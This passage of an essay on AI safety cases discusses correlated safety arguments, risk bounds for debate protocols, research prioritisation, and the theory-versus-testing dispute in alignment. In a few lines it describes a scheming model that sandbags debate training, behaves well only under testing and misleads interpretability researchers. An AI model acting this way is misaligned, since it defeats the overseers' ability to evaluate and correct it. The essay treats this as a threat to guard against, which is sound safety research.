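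Separate arguments that an AI model is safe can all fail for the same reason. A scheming model might hold back in debate training, behave well in tests and try to mislead people who study its internal workings. An argument that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as one based on the datacentre's lack of an outside connection, therefore adds more than another behavioural test does. The same problem can arise within one argument. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes it for a majority vote over pieces of evidence that share a flaw.

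Combining arguments also fails if they support different steps of one larger argument. The nine assumptions in the debate case must all hold, so each new step adds a way to fail. A second argument helps only if it supports the same conclusion by another route.

### Certifying, designing and choosing research

A theorem that is useless for one decision may be valuable for another. To certify a deployment, a developer needs an absolute limit on risk, which requires both a small $b$ and strong evidence for $A$. A loose bound cannot provide this limit, however weak its assumption. The developer therefore needs a sharp bound whose assumption they can test or make true, for example by cutting off the datacentre's outside connection and resetting it after each run.

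A theorem with a doubtful assumption can still help a developer choose between designs that share the assumption, because the choice requires only a comparison. Suppose two debate protocols both need reliable judges, and there is a 50% chance that the judges are reliable. If they are, the first protocol causes harm with probability 10% and the second with probability 1%. If they are not, harm could be certain, so the upper bounds on total risk are 55% and 50.5%, and the developer could not certify either protocol. But if unreliable judges would make harm equally likely under both, the second protocol is better, whatever the probability that the judges are reliable.

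This comparison works only if 10% and 1% are close to the real risks. If they are upper bounds, the first protocol may just have a looser proof, as with the cryptosystems that lack a worst-case reduction but may be no less secure. Lower bounds can show that a difference lies in the protocols rather than the proofs, for example if theorists prove that every protocol of one type must ask at least 820 questions, while another type needs only 100.

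The risk inequality can also help researchers decide what to work on. For the theorem with the strong assumption, experiments that raised the probability of $A$ from 80% to 90% would lower the limit from about 20% to 10%, while a proof that reduced $b$ from 0.1% to zero would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A better proof would be more useful for the theorem with the weak assumption, because halving $b$ would lower the limit from 30.7% to about 16%, whereas removing all doubt about $A$ would lower it only to 30%.

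*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute uses safety cases to divide a broad claim about safety into smaller problems, which different researchers can work on in parallel using proofs or experiments. Here, an assumption that nobody can yet support is useful because it identifies a research problem.

Guan and Hou propose something similar after failing to train models in prover-estimator debate. They would first check that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then check that the subclaims make sense, and then train Bob alone until his estimates are accurate. They would train both debaters together only after these steps, and then test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments. This order would let researchers see which assumption had failed.

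### The dispute over theorems in alignment

Supporters of theory argue that tests cannot cover the most important cases. A model may behave differently once it detects that it isn't being tested, and people cannot grade answers to questions they don't understand. A theorem can cover inputs nobody has tried and models nobody has built, as long as its assumptions hold for them. Proofs also reveal errors in designs. When researchers found that the main theorem on prover-estimator debate was wrong, they changed the protocol as well as the proof.

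Sceptics reply that reality often violates conditions that nobody thought to list. A theorist might prove that training leads to a safe model if the weights change continuously. Real training changes them in small jumps, which could lead to a different outcome, and a computer can check every line of the proof without detecting this problem. Sceptics also point out that practice often comes before theory. People gambled long before anyone worked out the mathematics of probability, and central banks existed long before modern macroeconomics. Sceptics would rather build systems, see what goes wrong and correct it, and they worry that developers who wait for proofs will lose out to those who don't.

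Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers will get more than one chance. If failures are visible and reversible, repeated testing usually takes less work than proving theorems, and it doesn't require anyone to list every assumption. If the first serious failure could be permanent or go unnoticed, trial and error offers much less protection. Some sceptics conclude that the priority should be creating conditions in which developers can safely learn from failure. The debate safety case combines the two approaches, using theorems to show that debate rewards correct answers and a restricted setting to make individual mistakes tolerable.

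A theorem can be useful even if its assumptions are unproven. If someone proved that an AI system is safe provided that Goldbach's conjecture is true, many people would be willing to run the system, because they are more confident in the conjecture than they could be in any untested AI system. Most assumptions in alignment theorems are about models and people, and few of them yet warrant that much confidence.
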